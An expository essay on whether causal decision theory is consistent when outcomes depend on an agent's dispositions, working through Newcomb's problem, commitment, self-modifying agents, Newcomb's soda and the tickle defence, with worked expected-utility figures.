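# Is Causal Decision Theory Consistent When Outcomes Depend on an Agent's Dispositions?

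## Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and consistency over time

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. Under most versions, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Under EDT, an act can therefore count as good because it is a sign of something good, even if it does nothing to cause it.

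In most everyday choices the two theories agree. They can disagree when someone predicts a choice and acts on the prediction before the agent has chosen. What the agent receives then depends partly on her disposition, meaning which choice she makes in that dilemma, whether or not she has made it yet. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) argued that CDT fails in such dilemmas. He claimed that causal agents are inconsistent over time, would by their own standards rather follow a different theory, leave out of their deliberation things they believe their decisions determine, and predictably end up poorer than agents who choose otherwise. Causal decision theorists have replies to all of these charges, but the replies are better in some dilemmas than in others. The oldest of these dilemmas is Newcomb's problem.

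### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. She knows all of this.

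| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Yudkowsky's first version of the problem, the predictor has a perfect record over a thousand games. The problem also works with an imperfect predictor, and the arithmetic is more instructive with one who is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

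An evidential theorist asks how good each act would be as news. The formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, and u is the value she puts on the outcome. If value is proportional to money, this gives:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

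So she one-boxes, and the difference between the two sums is large. She would still one-box with a much worse predictor, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%, the point at which the two sums are equal.

A causal theorist objects to the use of P(S | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the worry with a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does nothing to the second. Conditional probabilities register evidence of this sort along with real influence, and the causal theorist wants only the influence. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981, the formula is

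U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

Here each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Her probability for K is the one she has already, with no adjustment for the act under consideration. In Newcomb's problem only two such hypotheses matter: the box is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does. Let p be her credence that it is full. Then:

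- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, instead wrote the causal formula using the probability that a state would obtain if the agent acted in a certain way. Their version gives the same result in this problem.

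Suppose a causal agent knows that she is going to two-box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then about 0.1, so she expects $101,000, the same figure the evidential theorist would give her. They disagree about the value of one-boxing. The evidential theorist puts it at $900,000, while the causal agent puts it at $100,000 because she thinks that if she left the transparent box behind, the opaque box would be just as likely to be empty as it is now.

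The causal verdict also follows from the simpler principle of dominance, which says that if one act is better than another in every state, an agent should choose the better act. This reasoning can mislead when acts affect which state occurs. The encyclopedia entry describes a student who concludes that he shouldn't study because studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and wasted effort if he is going to fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's problem is different because the agent's choice has no influence on the box. Some one-boxers think that a perfect predictor would settle the matter in their favour, because the only possible results would then be $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal theorists such as Howard Sobel hold that even then, an agent who one-boxed and found the million would have done better by taking the other box as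 well.

One-boxers tend to end up richer than two-boxers, and they use this to argue for one-boxing. But the difference in wealth does not by itself show that causal decision theory is inconsistent, which requires a standard for how an agent's choices at one time should fit with her wishes at another.

### Plans that people do not keep

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she chooses what she would have wanted in advance to choose. The idea comes from economics. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who picks the best plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth over time and remains free to reconsider. He argued that she generally won't follow the plan, even if her circumstances and desires turn out exactly as she expected.

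The trouble comes from how people discount the future. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and must choose between 10 units of pleasure on day 5 and 15 units on day 6. On day 0 the earlier reward is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the later one 15/7, or about 2.1, so she plans to wait. On day 5 the earlier reward is worth 10 and the later one 7.5, so she takes the earlier one. She has learned nothing in between, but her weights have changed because both rewards are now closer. Strotz proved that in his model the conflict disappears only if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that the weight on a date t years away is k to the power t for a fixed k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957, and she has no reason to revise her plan.

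Strotz did not think the reversal itself irrational. He thought it would be irrational to stay with a plan merely because it used to be the best one. In his view, rationality requires a person to foresee the conflict, and he described two ways of dealing with it. She can commit herself by taking an earlier step that fixes the later choice, or she can plan consistently by choosing the best of the plans that she will actually carry out. Strotz illustrates commitment with an epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which the hero has his crew tie him up, and with his own decision to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

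Discounting is not the only source of reversals. Preferences about risk can produce them too, and Yudkowsky uses an example built on a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer B to A in the first pair below and C to D in the second:

- A: a 33/34 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
- B: $2,400 for certain
- C: a 33/100 chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing
- D: a 34/100 chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing

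No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences. C is a 34/100 chance of playing A, and D is a 34/100 chance of playing B. If u($2,400) is greater than 33/34 × u($2,500) + 1/34 × u($0), then multiplying both sides by 34/100 and adding 66/100 × u($0) to each shows that D has a higher expected utility than C. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C.

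Suppose such a person faces a switch with two settings, X and Y. At noon an experimenter rolls a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34 the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, the experimenter checks the switch at five past twelve. If it is set to Y, she receives $2,400. If it is set to X, the experimenter rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon she is in effect choosing between C and D, so she pays a penny to move it to X. If the game survives the noon roll, she is choosing between A and B, so she pays another penny to move it back. She has then spent two cents to leave the switch where it started, or one cent for nothing if the game ended at noon. Either way she would have done better never to touch it, and she could have worked this out at the start.

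### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The person who pays both pennies is naive, or myopic, because she acts on her current preferences without considering what she will want later. A sophisticated agent foresees that after noon she would pay to undo the change, so she doesn't buy it. She keeps her pennies and ends up with D, although before noon she would rather have C. If someone offers to lock the switch at X, she may well pay for the lock, and then she gets C minus the price. A resolute agent pays one penny before noon to move the switch to X and leaves it there, so she gets the gamble she wanted without needing a lock.

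The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the resolute agent in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) and then in a 1990 book. He argued mainly that a sophisticated agent, who treats her later self as an opponent to outmanoeuvre, must either settle for second best or give something up to constrain her later choices. Over many such problems, he argued, she would do worse than someone who can simply make a plan and keep it.

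At one minute past twelve, the resolute agent seems to act against her own preference for B over A. McClennen denied this. He held that a rational agent never acts contrary to her preferences among the acts open to her at the time of choice. On his account, the resolute agent stops ranking outcomes as though they had no history, and once she has a plan, she prefers the act it requires. McClennen's *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), a chapter of the later book, locates the disagreement more exactly. An agent whose way of ranking gambles violates certain conditions can depart from her plan in a series of choices, but only if she also accepts some further assumptions. One of these is separability, which requires her to treat what remains of the series as if it were a new problem. A resolute agent rejects separability, but Strotz's agent accepts it. So does the usual causal agent, who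 considers only what she can still bring about when she stands in front of the boxes.

Resoluteness seems to come naturally to people. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) classified experimental subjects by how they made a series of decisions about a sum of money. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. The experiment doesn't settle whether people are right to choose resolutely.

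The hardest test for resoluteness is a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that will make her ill for a day. The money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she need not drink to keep it. But if she expects to see no reason to drink once she has the money, she can hardly form the intention. McClennen and David Gauthier held that she should adopt the plan and then drink, because rationality consists in deliberating in the way that serves her best, even if that doesn't mean choosing the best act each time. Many philosophers find this conclusion plainly wrong, since drinking the toxin gains her nothing by the time she does it, just as leaving $1,000 on the table gains nothing once the boxes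 are in place.

### An inconsistent agent or a hard situation?

A causal agent who hears of Newcomb's problem early enough would want to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. If she hasn't bound herself, she takes both boxes when the time comes to choose. This looks like the Allais switch, but with a much larger loss.

The resemblance is imperfect, because the person at the switch reverses their ranking of the same two gambles at noon, whereas the causal agent never changes her ranking of outcomes and would always prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. A game of McClennen's that Yudkowsky also discusses may be a closer match. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column then either shares or grabs.

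| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays safe | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column gains a point by grabbing, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, and each gets 2 points. Column would give up a little of his payoff to bind himself to sharing, provided Row knew about it, because Row would then trust him. Yet his preferences never reverse. He wants to bind himself to change what Row does, and a causal theorist can say the same of the agent who wants to bind herself before the predictor moves.

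That reply does not cover every case. In Newcomb Insurance, a case devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a causal agent's separate choices add up to a plan she could not endorse. Schwarz (2021) works through it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing her boxes, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75; a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Since the predictor is very reliable, she will bet that the forecast was right. If she one-boxes and makes that bet, she gains $125 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and loses $75 if not. Had she two-boxed and bet the other way, she would have gained $175 or lost $25, which is $50 better in either case. If she two-boxes and bets that the forecast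 was right, the opposite pair of choices is again $50 better in either case. So if she applied the dominance reasoning that favours two-boxing to whole plans, she would reject the plan that her separate choices add up to.

Dynamic consistency, as Schwarz defines it, holds when the plans an agent could rationally choose in advance are exactly those she could rationally carry out step by step. He accepts that some forms of CDT violate it here but denies that this is obviously a flaw. His defence is that at each moment the agent controls only her present act and has to treat her later acts like another person's. Two prisoners who each betray the other would both have done better by staying silent, but neither could bring that about alone. This defence is fairly convincing if the agent one-boxes, as she does on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT. With a reliable predictor, she then nearly always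 collects $125, while the plan that dominates hers nearly always loses $25. The defence is less convincing if she two-boxes, because she then gets $25 when another pair of choices would have paid $75 for certain.

Reflective consistency is a wider standard that applies to an agent's decision rule as well as to her particular choices. An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by her own decision rule, she does not prefer to have a different one. On Yudkowsky's account, anyone who is dynamically inconsistent is also reflectively inconsistent. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without any reversal of preference, for instance because somebody will punish her for the rule she uses.

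Almost nobody disputes that a causal agent would pay to face Newcomb's problem as a one-boxer. Column would also pay to face Row as someone who shares, and his trouble seems to come from the game he is in. But Row has to learn of Column's promise before it can help him, whereas the predictor foresees a one-boxer equally well whether she committed herself last week or decides in front of the boxes. Does the causal agent's choice to take both boxes show an inconsistency in her theory, or only that she is in a hard situation?

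## Newcomb's problem considered in advance

### What an early commitment is worth

Suppose a causal agent learns on Sunday that she will face the two boxes on Tuesday, and that the predictor will examine her on Monday. Yudkowsky supposes that she can make resolutions she will automatically carry out, with no chance to reconsider. If she resolves on Sunday to take only the opaque box, the predictor will examine someone who is certain to one-box. Her resolution then helps cause the million to be in the box, and a causal agent gives full weight to that effect when deciding what to resolve.

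She uses the same formula as she would in front of the boxes, but with different hypotheses. On Tuesday the opaque box is either full or empty, whatever she does. On Sunday its contents still depend on her, and she puts most of her credence in the hypothesis that it will be full if she binds herself and empty if she doesn't. Suppose again that the predictor is 90% accurate, and let p be her credence on Tuesday that the box is full.

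| | Value on Sunday, before the prediction | Value on Tuesday, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Bind herself to one-boxing | $900,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Stay free, and so two-box | $101,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

She would therefore pay up to $799,000 on Sunday to make the resolution, but by Tuesday she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid making it. Someone who simply one-boxes when she reaches the boxes also gets $900,000 on average, without paying anything.

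Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider a version in which the agent can commit herself by paying $300,000 to sign a contract that requires her to pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, two-boxing brings her $999,000 if the opaque box is full and costs her $1,000 if it is empty, while one-boxing brings $1,000,000 or nothing. The contract changes the payoffs but not the rule she follows on Tuesday, so her own dominance reasoning leads her to one-box, and a predictor who understands this fills the box. The causal agent signs if she is offered the contract before the prediction and refuses if she is offered it afterwards. The evidential agents never sign, because they expect to one-box anyway.

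A causal agent wants to bind herself in only some of the cases where her choice would be bad news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares Newcomb's problem with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A causal agent would turn down an offer to bind her to abstain from smoking, however early it came, because abstaining would not affect the lesion. But she will pay to bind herself before Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to what she is going to do.

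### Has any preference reversed?

A causal theorist can accept all of these figures and still deny that the agent's preferences have changed. On Sunday, the agent would most like to take both boxes after the predictor has judged her to be a one-boxer. She settles for really one-boxing, and so for giving up the $1,000, because she has no other way to get the box filled.

Column is in the same position in McClennen's game. In the causal theorist's reply, as Yudkowsky presents it, Column's commitment must both make him share and let Row know that he will. A private resolution might do only the first, in which case Row would not expect him to share and would play safe. Column would share anyway and get 1 point, his worst result. The person at the Allais switch has only her own choice to control, so a private resolution to leave the switch alone gets her the gamble she wanted.

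An agent who binds herself to one-boxing on Sunday gives up the $1,000, but she also causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the other box. If she one-boxes freely on Tuesday, she only gives up the $1,000. The causal theorist says that because the two decisions have different effects, she can want the first and reject the second without changing her mind about anything. Similarly, nobody calls people inconsistent for wanting a vaccine before they catch a disease but not afterwards.

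An agent can meet a fairly strict formal standard of consistency and still buy the commitment. Everitt and colleagues call an agent time inconsistent if she makes a plan and then departs from it even though everything has gone as she expected. Their causal agent can't do this, because she works out her last choice first and fits the earlier ones to it, much as Strotz recommended. She still pays the $300,000, foreseeing exactly what she will do on Tuesday with and without the contract.

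### Counting decisions by their outcomes

Unlike someone who gets vaccinated late, a one-boxer who decides late doesn't act late, since she takes the one box at the same moment on Tuesday whether she decided two days or two seconds before. Yudkowsky's answer relies on this difference. He calls a dilemma time-invariant if, for any agent who takes a fixed action at a fixed time, the outcome is the same regardless of when she decided to take it. He suggests that paying to decide early in such a dilemma is a sign of dynamic inconsistency, because people who decide early do no better, even before subtracting what they paid, than people who choose the same option late.

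Column may pass this test. McClennen does not say that Row can predict Column's choice no matter how late Column makes it, so Column may need to do something extra that Row can check, as governments do when they want other governments to believe them. If Row could predict Column as well as the predictor predicts the agent, Column would fail the test too. Newcomb's predictor is equally good at predicting people who committed themselves and people who decide on the spot, so a one-boxer finds the million 90% of the time in either case. The causal agent who pays $799,000 on Sunday could therefore have had the same result for nothing if she were someone who would take one box on Tuesday.

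A causal theorist will say that this argument begs the question by comparing the wrong things. The agent who committed herself on Sunday brought about the million, while the agent who one-boxes on the spot merely receives it and would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and concedes that his argument "only thinly conceals" the original disagreement, since it depends on whether two agents get the same outcome and not on whether each of them caused it.

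Yudkowsky defends his test by comparing causal agents with evidential ones. Evidential agents also sometimes pay to decide early, and they could excuse this on the grounds that the early and late decisions give them different news. If we reject that excuse because the outcomes are the same, he argues, we should in fairness also reject the causal agent's excuse that the two decisions have different effects. This is a good argument against a causal theorist who calls evidential agents inconsistent by looking only at outcomes. It is weaker against one who thinks an agent gets the outcomes she wants by causing them, not by receiving good news.

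The causal side has a similar difficulty. When a causal theorist says that the spontaneous one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes, he imagines changing her act while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is how causal decision theory evaluates options, so it can't serve as independent support for the theory. In their view, every theory of this kind has its own notion of which acts dominate others.

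Time-invariance can therefore persuade only people already inclined to judge choices by how those who make them fare. But it does show that the causal agent is in an odd position, since only her own rule prevents her from getting the same result for free. Yudkowsky doesn't press the charge of dynamic inconsistency further here, and he later allows that causal theorists may keep disputing it, because the agent never reverses her ranking of two outcomes or two gambles.

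### Preferring a different rule

His next charge does not need a reversal. The causal agent in this case is an artificial intelligence that can rewrite its own source code. Before the predictor examines it, the agent considers a patched rule, identical to its present one except that it takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The agent judges rewriting itself by its effects, as it does any other act. With a perfect predictor, the patched rule earns $1,000,000 and the present one $1,000. By its present rule, the agent therefore prefers to have the patched one, so it is reflectively inconsistent. It may prefer some third rule even more, but the charge requires only that it prefer some rule to its own.

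An agent who can't edit herself can fail in the same way. For Yudkowsky, this includes a two-boxer who thinks about the problem in advance and regrets that she isn't a one-boxer. He also admits that he knows of no general method for comparing the value of decision rules. We can compare them only in particular problems, where we can calculate what each rule would lead to.

Yudkowsky's view is that a dynamically inconsistent agent must also be reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes that her future self would decide differently. This needs a qualification, which Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, helps to supply. He takes up a property that the philosopher Brian Skyrms had named in 1982. A decision rule is self-recommending if, judged by the rule itself, no way of choosing is better than the way its followers actually choose. Meacham gives three kinds of case in which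 a perfectly good rule would fail this test:

- An agent knows that a coin landed heads, but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it.
- An agent cares about everyone's happiness now, but expects to care only about money later.
- An alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but expects that she would start drinking.

The agent who expects to turn greedy wishes that her later self would choose differently, but she objects to her later values and may have no objection to the rule of maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky's implication holds only if a "decision rule" includes everything that determines the agent's later choices, including her values.

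None of these explanations applies to the causal agent. Between Sunday and Tuesday she forgets nothing, keeps the same preferences and always follows her rule. If she would still prefer a different rule, the reason must lie in her current rule or in the situation.

She can escape the charge by valuing the rule for its own sake. Yudkowsky describes an agent so proud of her clear thinking that she refuses the predictor's bribe with contempt and feels no regret. With the 90% predictor, she would have to value keeping her rule at more than $799,000. He calls such an agent consistent, but only trivially. An agent could make any rule pass the test by valuing it enough, even a rule of choosing in alphabetical order, so her consistency is no evidence that her rule is good. Few people would admire her for keeping it if the opaque box might hold a cure for her daughter's cancer.

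Most causal theorists don't take this way out. Yudkowsky quotes an exchange that the philosopher James Joyce wrote in 1999 between Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the refusing type. But she says that this is a wish for Irene's options, and that someone with the options Rachel had should take the money, whatever type she is. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky answers that Rachel wants only Irene's disposition to refuse, not her genes or even her reasons. In his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he had already stated the principle that a rational agent never envies another person's mere choices.

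Rachel's answer is strongest on Tuesday, once the predictor has examined her and she can no longer do anything about her type. On Sunday her type is still partly up to her, and by her own rule she should change it.​

If causal agents with enough warning will turn themselves into one-boxers, a causal theorist can argue that the theory may not need replacing, because agents who follow it will correct the fault themselves.

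### What a causal agent would rewrite herself into

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay encourages this hope. He wrote that an AI that two-boxes will modify itself to one-box if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. He added that if it doesn't know what form the problem will take, it would have to become an agent whose disposition generally earns high rewards in such problems. The first claim is right for predictions that haven't been made yet, but the second overstates how far a causal agent would modify itself.

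Suppose she rewrites her rule on Sunday and will play two games on Tuesday. One predictor examined her on Saturday, and the other will examine her on Monday. She compares a general rule of one-boxing with a dated rule, under which she one-boxes only if the prediction came after the rewriting. The two rules do equally well against Monday's predictor. But Saturday's predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so by her own reckoning the dated rule gets her $1,000 more in that game. She therefore chooses the dated rule, and would pay up to $1,000 to keep its exception for earlier predictions.

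Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the result generally in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A causal agent would rewrite herself at time t so that she always made the choice that was best judged by what she could still cause at t. The new agent does well in every problem of this kind that begins after t but still does badly in those that began before. This successor is usually called "Son of CDT", which is also the title of its entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital.

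They illustrate the point with an agent who is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite herself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she misses that chance and gets another after the copying, she leaves her rule alone, because she can no longer affect what the copy does, even though it has the same chance and will decide the same way. Her preferences are the same at both times, but what she can influence has changed. The same change happens to the causal agent between Sunday and Tuesday, which is why she would not trust her later self with the decision.

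The dated rule requires her to know when each prediction was made. If she can't tell, she gains $799,000 by one-boxing in each game where the prediction comes after the rewriting and loses $1,000 in each of the others. She should then adopt the general rule if more than one game in 800 has a prediction made after the rewriting. In practice, ignorance about dates might make a causal agent behave much like a general one-boxer.

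When she does know the dates, the exception can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of a rich AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If it were going to do so, he would foresee this from the code and not release the virus. But the system reasons that his forecast depends on the old code, which it can no longer change. If he is going to release the virus anyway, the system would lose $150 million by refusing, compared with $100 million by paying. So it doesn't rewrite itself, he releases the virus, and it pays. Depending on what it believes about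 his forecast, it might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

### A prediction made before the agent was born

Meacham considers the extreme case, in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. Even if the agent has a perfect power to bind herself and uses it from infancy, she is too late to influence what is in the box. Binding herself to one-box would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so she takes both boxes and, if the predictor is nearly perfect, almost certainly gets only $1,000. As Meacham points out, causal theorists can't excuse this result by saying that it befalls only agents who are unable to bind themselves, because this agent can. Gloria, Yudkowsky's imagined agent who always makes the choice whose disposition has the best expected outcome, would one-box even without advance warning and almost certainly get the million.

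Meacham's case also separates two tests of reflective consistency: whether the agent would change her rule when given the chance, and whether she has regrets. This causal agent never has a reason, by her own rule, to become a one-boxer, so she passes the first test all her life, though she is still poor. She may fail the second, which Yudkowsky sometimes suggests is enough to make her inconsistent, but her regret would be about something that happened before she existed. The causal theorist's comparison with unlucky genes is more plausible here than it was on Sunday, when she could have changed her type.

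She might still have a causal reason to one-box, depending on how the predictor works. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor that might make its forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulation is good enough, an agent facing the boxes can't be sure that she isn't the simulated one, whose choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Let q be her credence that she is the simulated agent. In the simplest version, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 for the real agent with probability q and costs $1,000 with probability 1 − q. If she cares about the real agent's money as she would about her own, she should one-box whenever q is above 1 in 1,001.

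This would work even if the predictor ran the simulation before she was born. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, similar reasoning lets causal agents follow the policy that looks best in advance in a much wider range of problems. They also develop an approach that does not model the world as running simulations. But the simple argument works only if she takes seriously the idea that she is inside the predictor's simulation. If the predictor had only made a shrewd guess from studying her parents, she would not have this reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

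## Newcomb's soda: a choice that reveals a cause it does not influence

Evidential agents sometimes want to bind themselves too. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, Newcomb's soda, the evidential agent would pay for a commitment, but the causal agent does not need one.

A subject in a double-blind trial drinks one of two sodas, which a pseudo-random algorithm picks for her with equal odds. She then chooses either chocolate or vanilla ice cream to eat. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda a strong desire for vanilla. The desire is unconscious, and she can only infer it from the ice cream she picks. After the trial, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000. Everyone who ate vanilla ice cream receives $1,000, whichever soda they drank. Of the earlier subjects who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and of those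 who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the Chocolate Soda in place of the full box and vanilla ice cream in place of the extra $1,000. An evidential agent values the two ice creams as follows:

| | Before she drinks the soda | In front of the ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 | 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 |
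| Chocolate | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 |

The first column uses even odds because a resolution made before the soda arrives is no evidence about which soda it will be. So she would pay up to $1,000 in advance to guarantee that she eats vanilla, and later up to $799,000 to eat chocolate instead. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem would do the reverse, paying up to $799,000 in advance and up to $1,000 later.

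In the soda trial, a causal agent never changes her mind. Both before and after she drinks, if her credence that she gets the Chocolate Soda is p, chocolate ice cream is worth p × $1,000,000 to her and vanilla is worth $1,000 more. The payoffs are the same however early she decides, so by Yudkowsky's test of time-invariance, the evidential agent is the dynamically inconsistent one here.

### A gene and a predictor

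The soda is a variant of what philosophers call Solomon's problem, after a version that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that rulers who do such things often face revolts, but only because uncharismatic rulers tend both to do them and to provoke revolts. Yudkowsky's version concerns chewing gum. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and it reports these death rates:

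| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk both for people with the gene and for people without it. Chewers still die more often overall, because the gene makes people both likely to chew and vulnerable to abscesses. Yudkowsky puts the overall death rates at 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else. The 90% can't be quite right, since chewers die at a rate of 89% with the gene and 8% without it, and no mixture of those comes to 90%. But if 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers had the gene, the overall rates would be about 85% and 15%, and the puzzle would be the same. An evidential agent who uses those overall rates refuses the gum. A causal agent holds her credence about the gene fixed and chews.

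Gibbard and Harper thought that Newcomb's problem had the same structure. Nozick was less sure, although he was a two-boxer. He challenged one-boxers to explain why it is right to follow dominance in one case but not in the other. Yudkowsky answers by asking what a causal agent would commit herself to in advance. She would bind herself to one-box, but she would not bind herself to refuse the gum, just as she would not bind herself to avoid smoking in the smoking lesion problem. If she refused the gum, she would lose its protection and her genes would stay the same.

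Newcomb's problem also has a common cause, since the agent's state of mind on Monday leads both to the predictor's forecast and to her choice on Tuesday. But she can change that state of mind, and with it the forecast, by resolving to one-box. If every player did so, a 90% predictor would fill nine boxes in ten. If every subject in the soda trial resolved beforehand to eat vanilla, half of them would still drink the Chocolate Soda, and the correlation between sodas and ice creams would disappear. The soda influences the agent's disposition in the trial, whereas her disposition influences what is in the box in Newcomb's problem. Gloria would therefore take one box and eat vanilla.

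Neither theory recommends that pair of choices, but people seem to find it natural. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them one-boxed, and all three settled on vanilla, although one first said chocolate. The sample is small, but these answers are hard to reconcile with Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal expected utility together. Suppose someone gives evidential utility a weight of w and causal utility a weight of 1 − w. She one-boxes if w × $799,000 is greater than (1 − w) × $1,000, which is true when w is above 1/800. The same sums are at stake in the soda trial, so she eats chocolate at the same weights, and no value of w makes her both one-box and eat vanilla.

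### Can introspection remove the bad news?

Evidential theorists have a reply to Solomon's problem known as the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Suppose that the gene makes people chew by giving them a desire to chew, and that the agent can feel this desire. Let T be the proposition that she has it. Once she knows T, she has already taken in the bad news about her genes, and going on to chew tells her nothing more:

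P(gene | chews & T) = P(gene | T)

Chewing is now evidence only that her throat will be protected, so the evidential agent chews. Similarly, a subject who noticed a craving for chocolate ice cream would conclude that she had probably drunk the Chocolate Soda, and would then eat vanilla for the extra $1,000. She would be doing what she had wanted in advance, so there would be no reversal.

Yudkowsky rules this out by stipulating that she has no more access to her new desire than to the firing of individual neurons. On Eells's account, an agent who can't feel the tickle can still make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about what is influencing her, and then reconsider. If she notices that she is leaning towards chocolate, she learns that she probably drank the Chocolate Soda, and it may seem that she can now safely switch to vanilla.

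This second version of the defence has a gap, which Schwarz points out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* for the case of smoking. Suppose the subject is 95% sure that she will eat chocolate. Her credence that she drank the Chocolate Soda has risen to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. But unless leaning towards chocolate has changed what she thinks a final choice of vanilla would show, her credence that she drank it, conditional on eating vanilla, is still 10%, and vanilla is still worth only $101,000. If she becomes certain that she will eat chocolate, eating it is no longer news, but by then she has already made up her mind. The value of vanilla is then also undefined, because it depends on a probability conditional on something she is certain won't happen.

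More elaborate models of deliberation let those conditional probabilities change. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, compares two such models for Newcomb's problem. In Skyrms's model, an agent keeps shifting towards whichever act currently looks better, and the evidential link between her choice and the box fades only as she becomes certain of what she will do. She can get stuck almost certain that she will one-box. In Huttegger's own model, the link keeps fading for as long as she deliberates, because she is still learning about her own attitudes, and she always ends up certain that she will two-box. He accepts that evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective. A subject who suspects that a hidden desire will determine which ice cream she picks seems to be such an agent.

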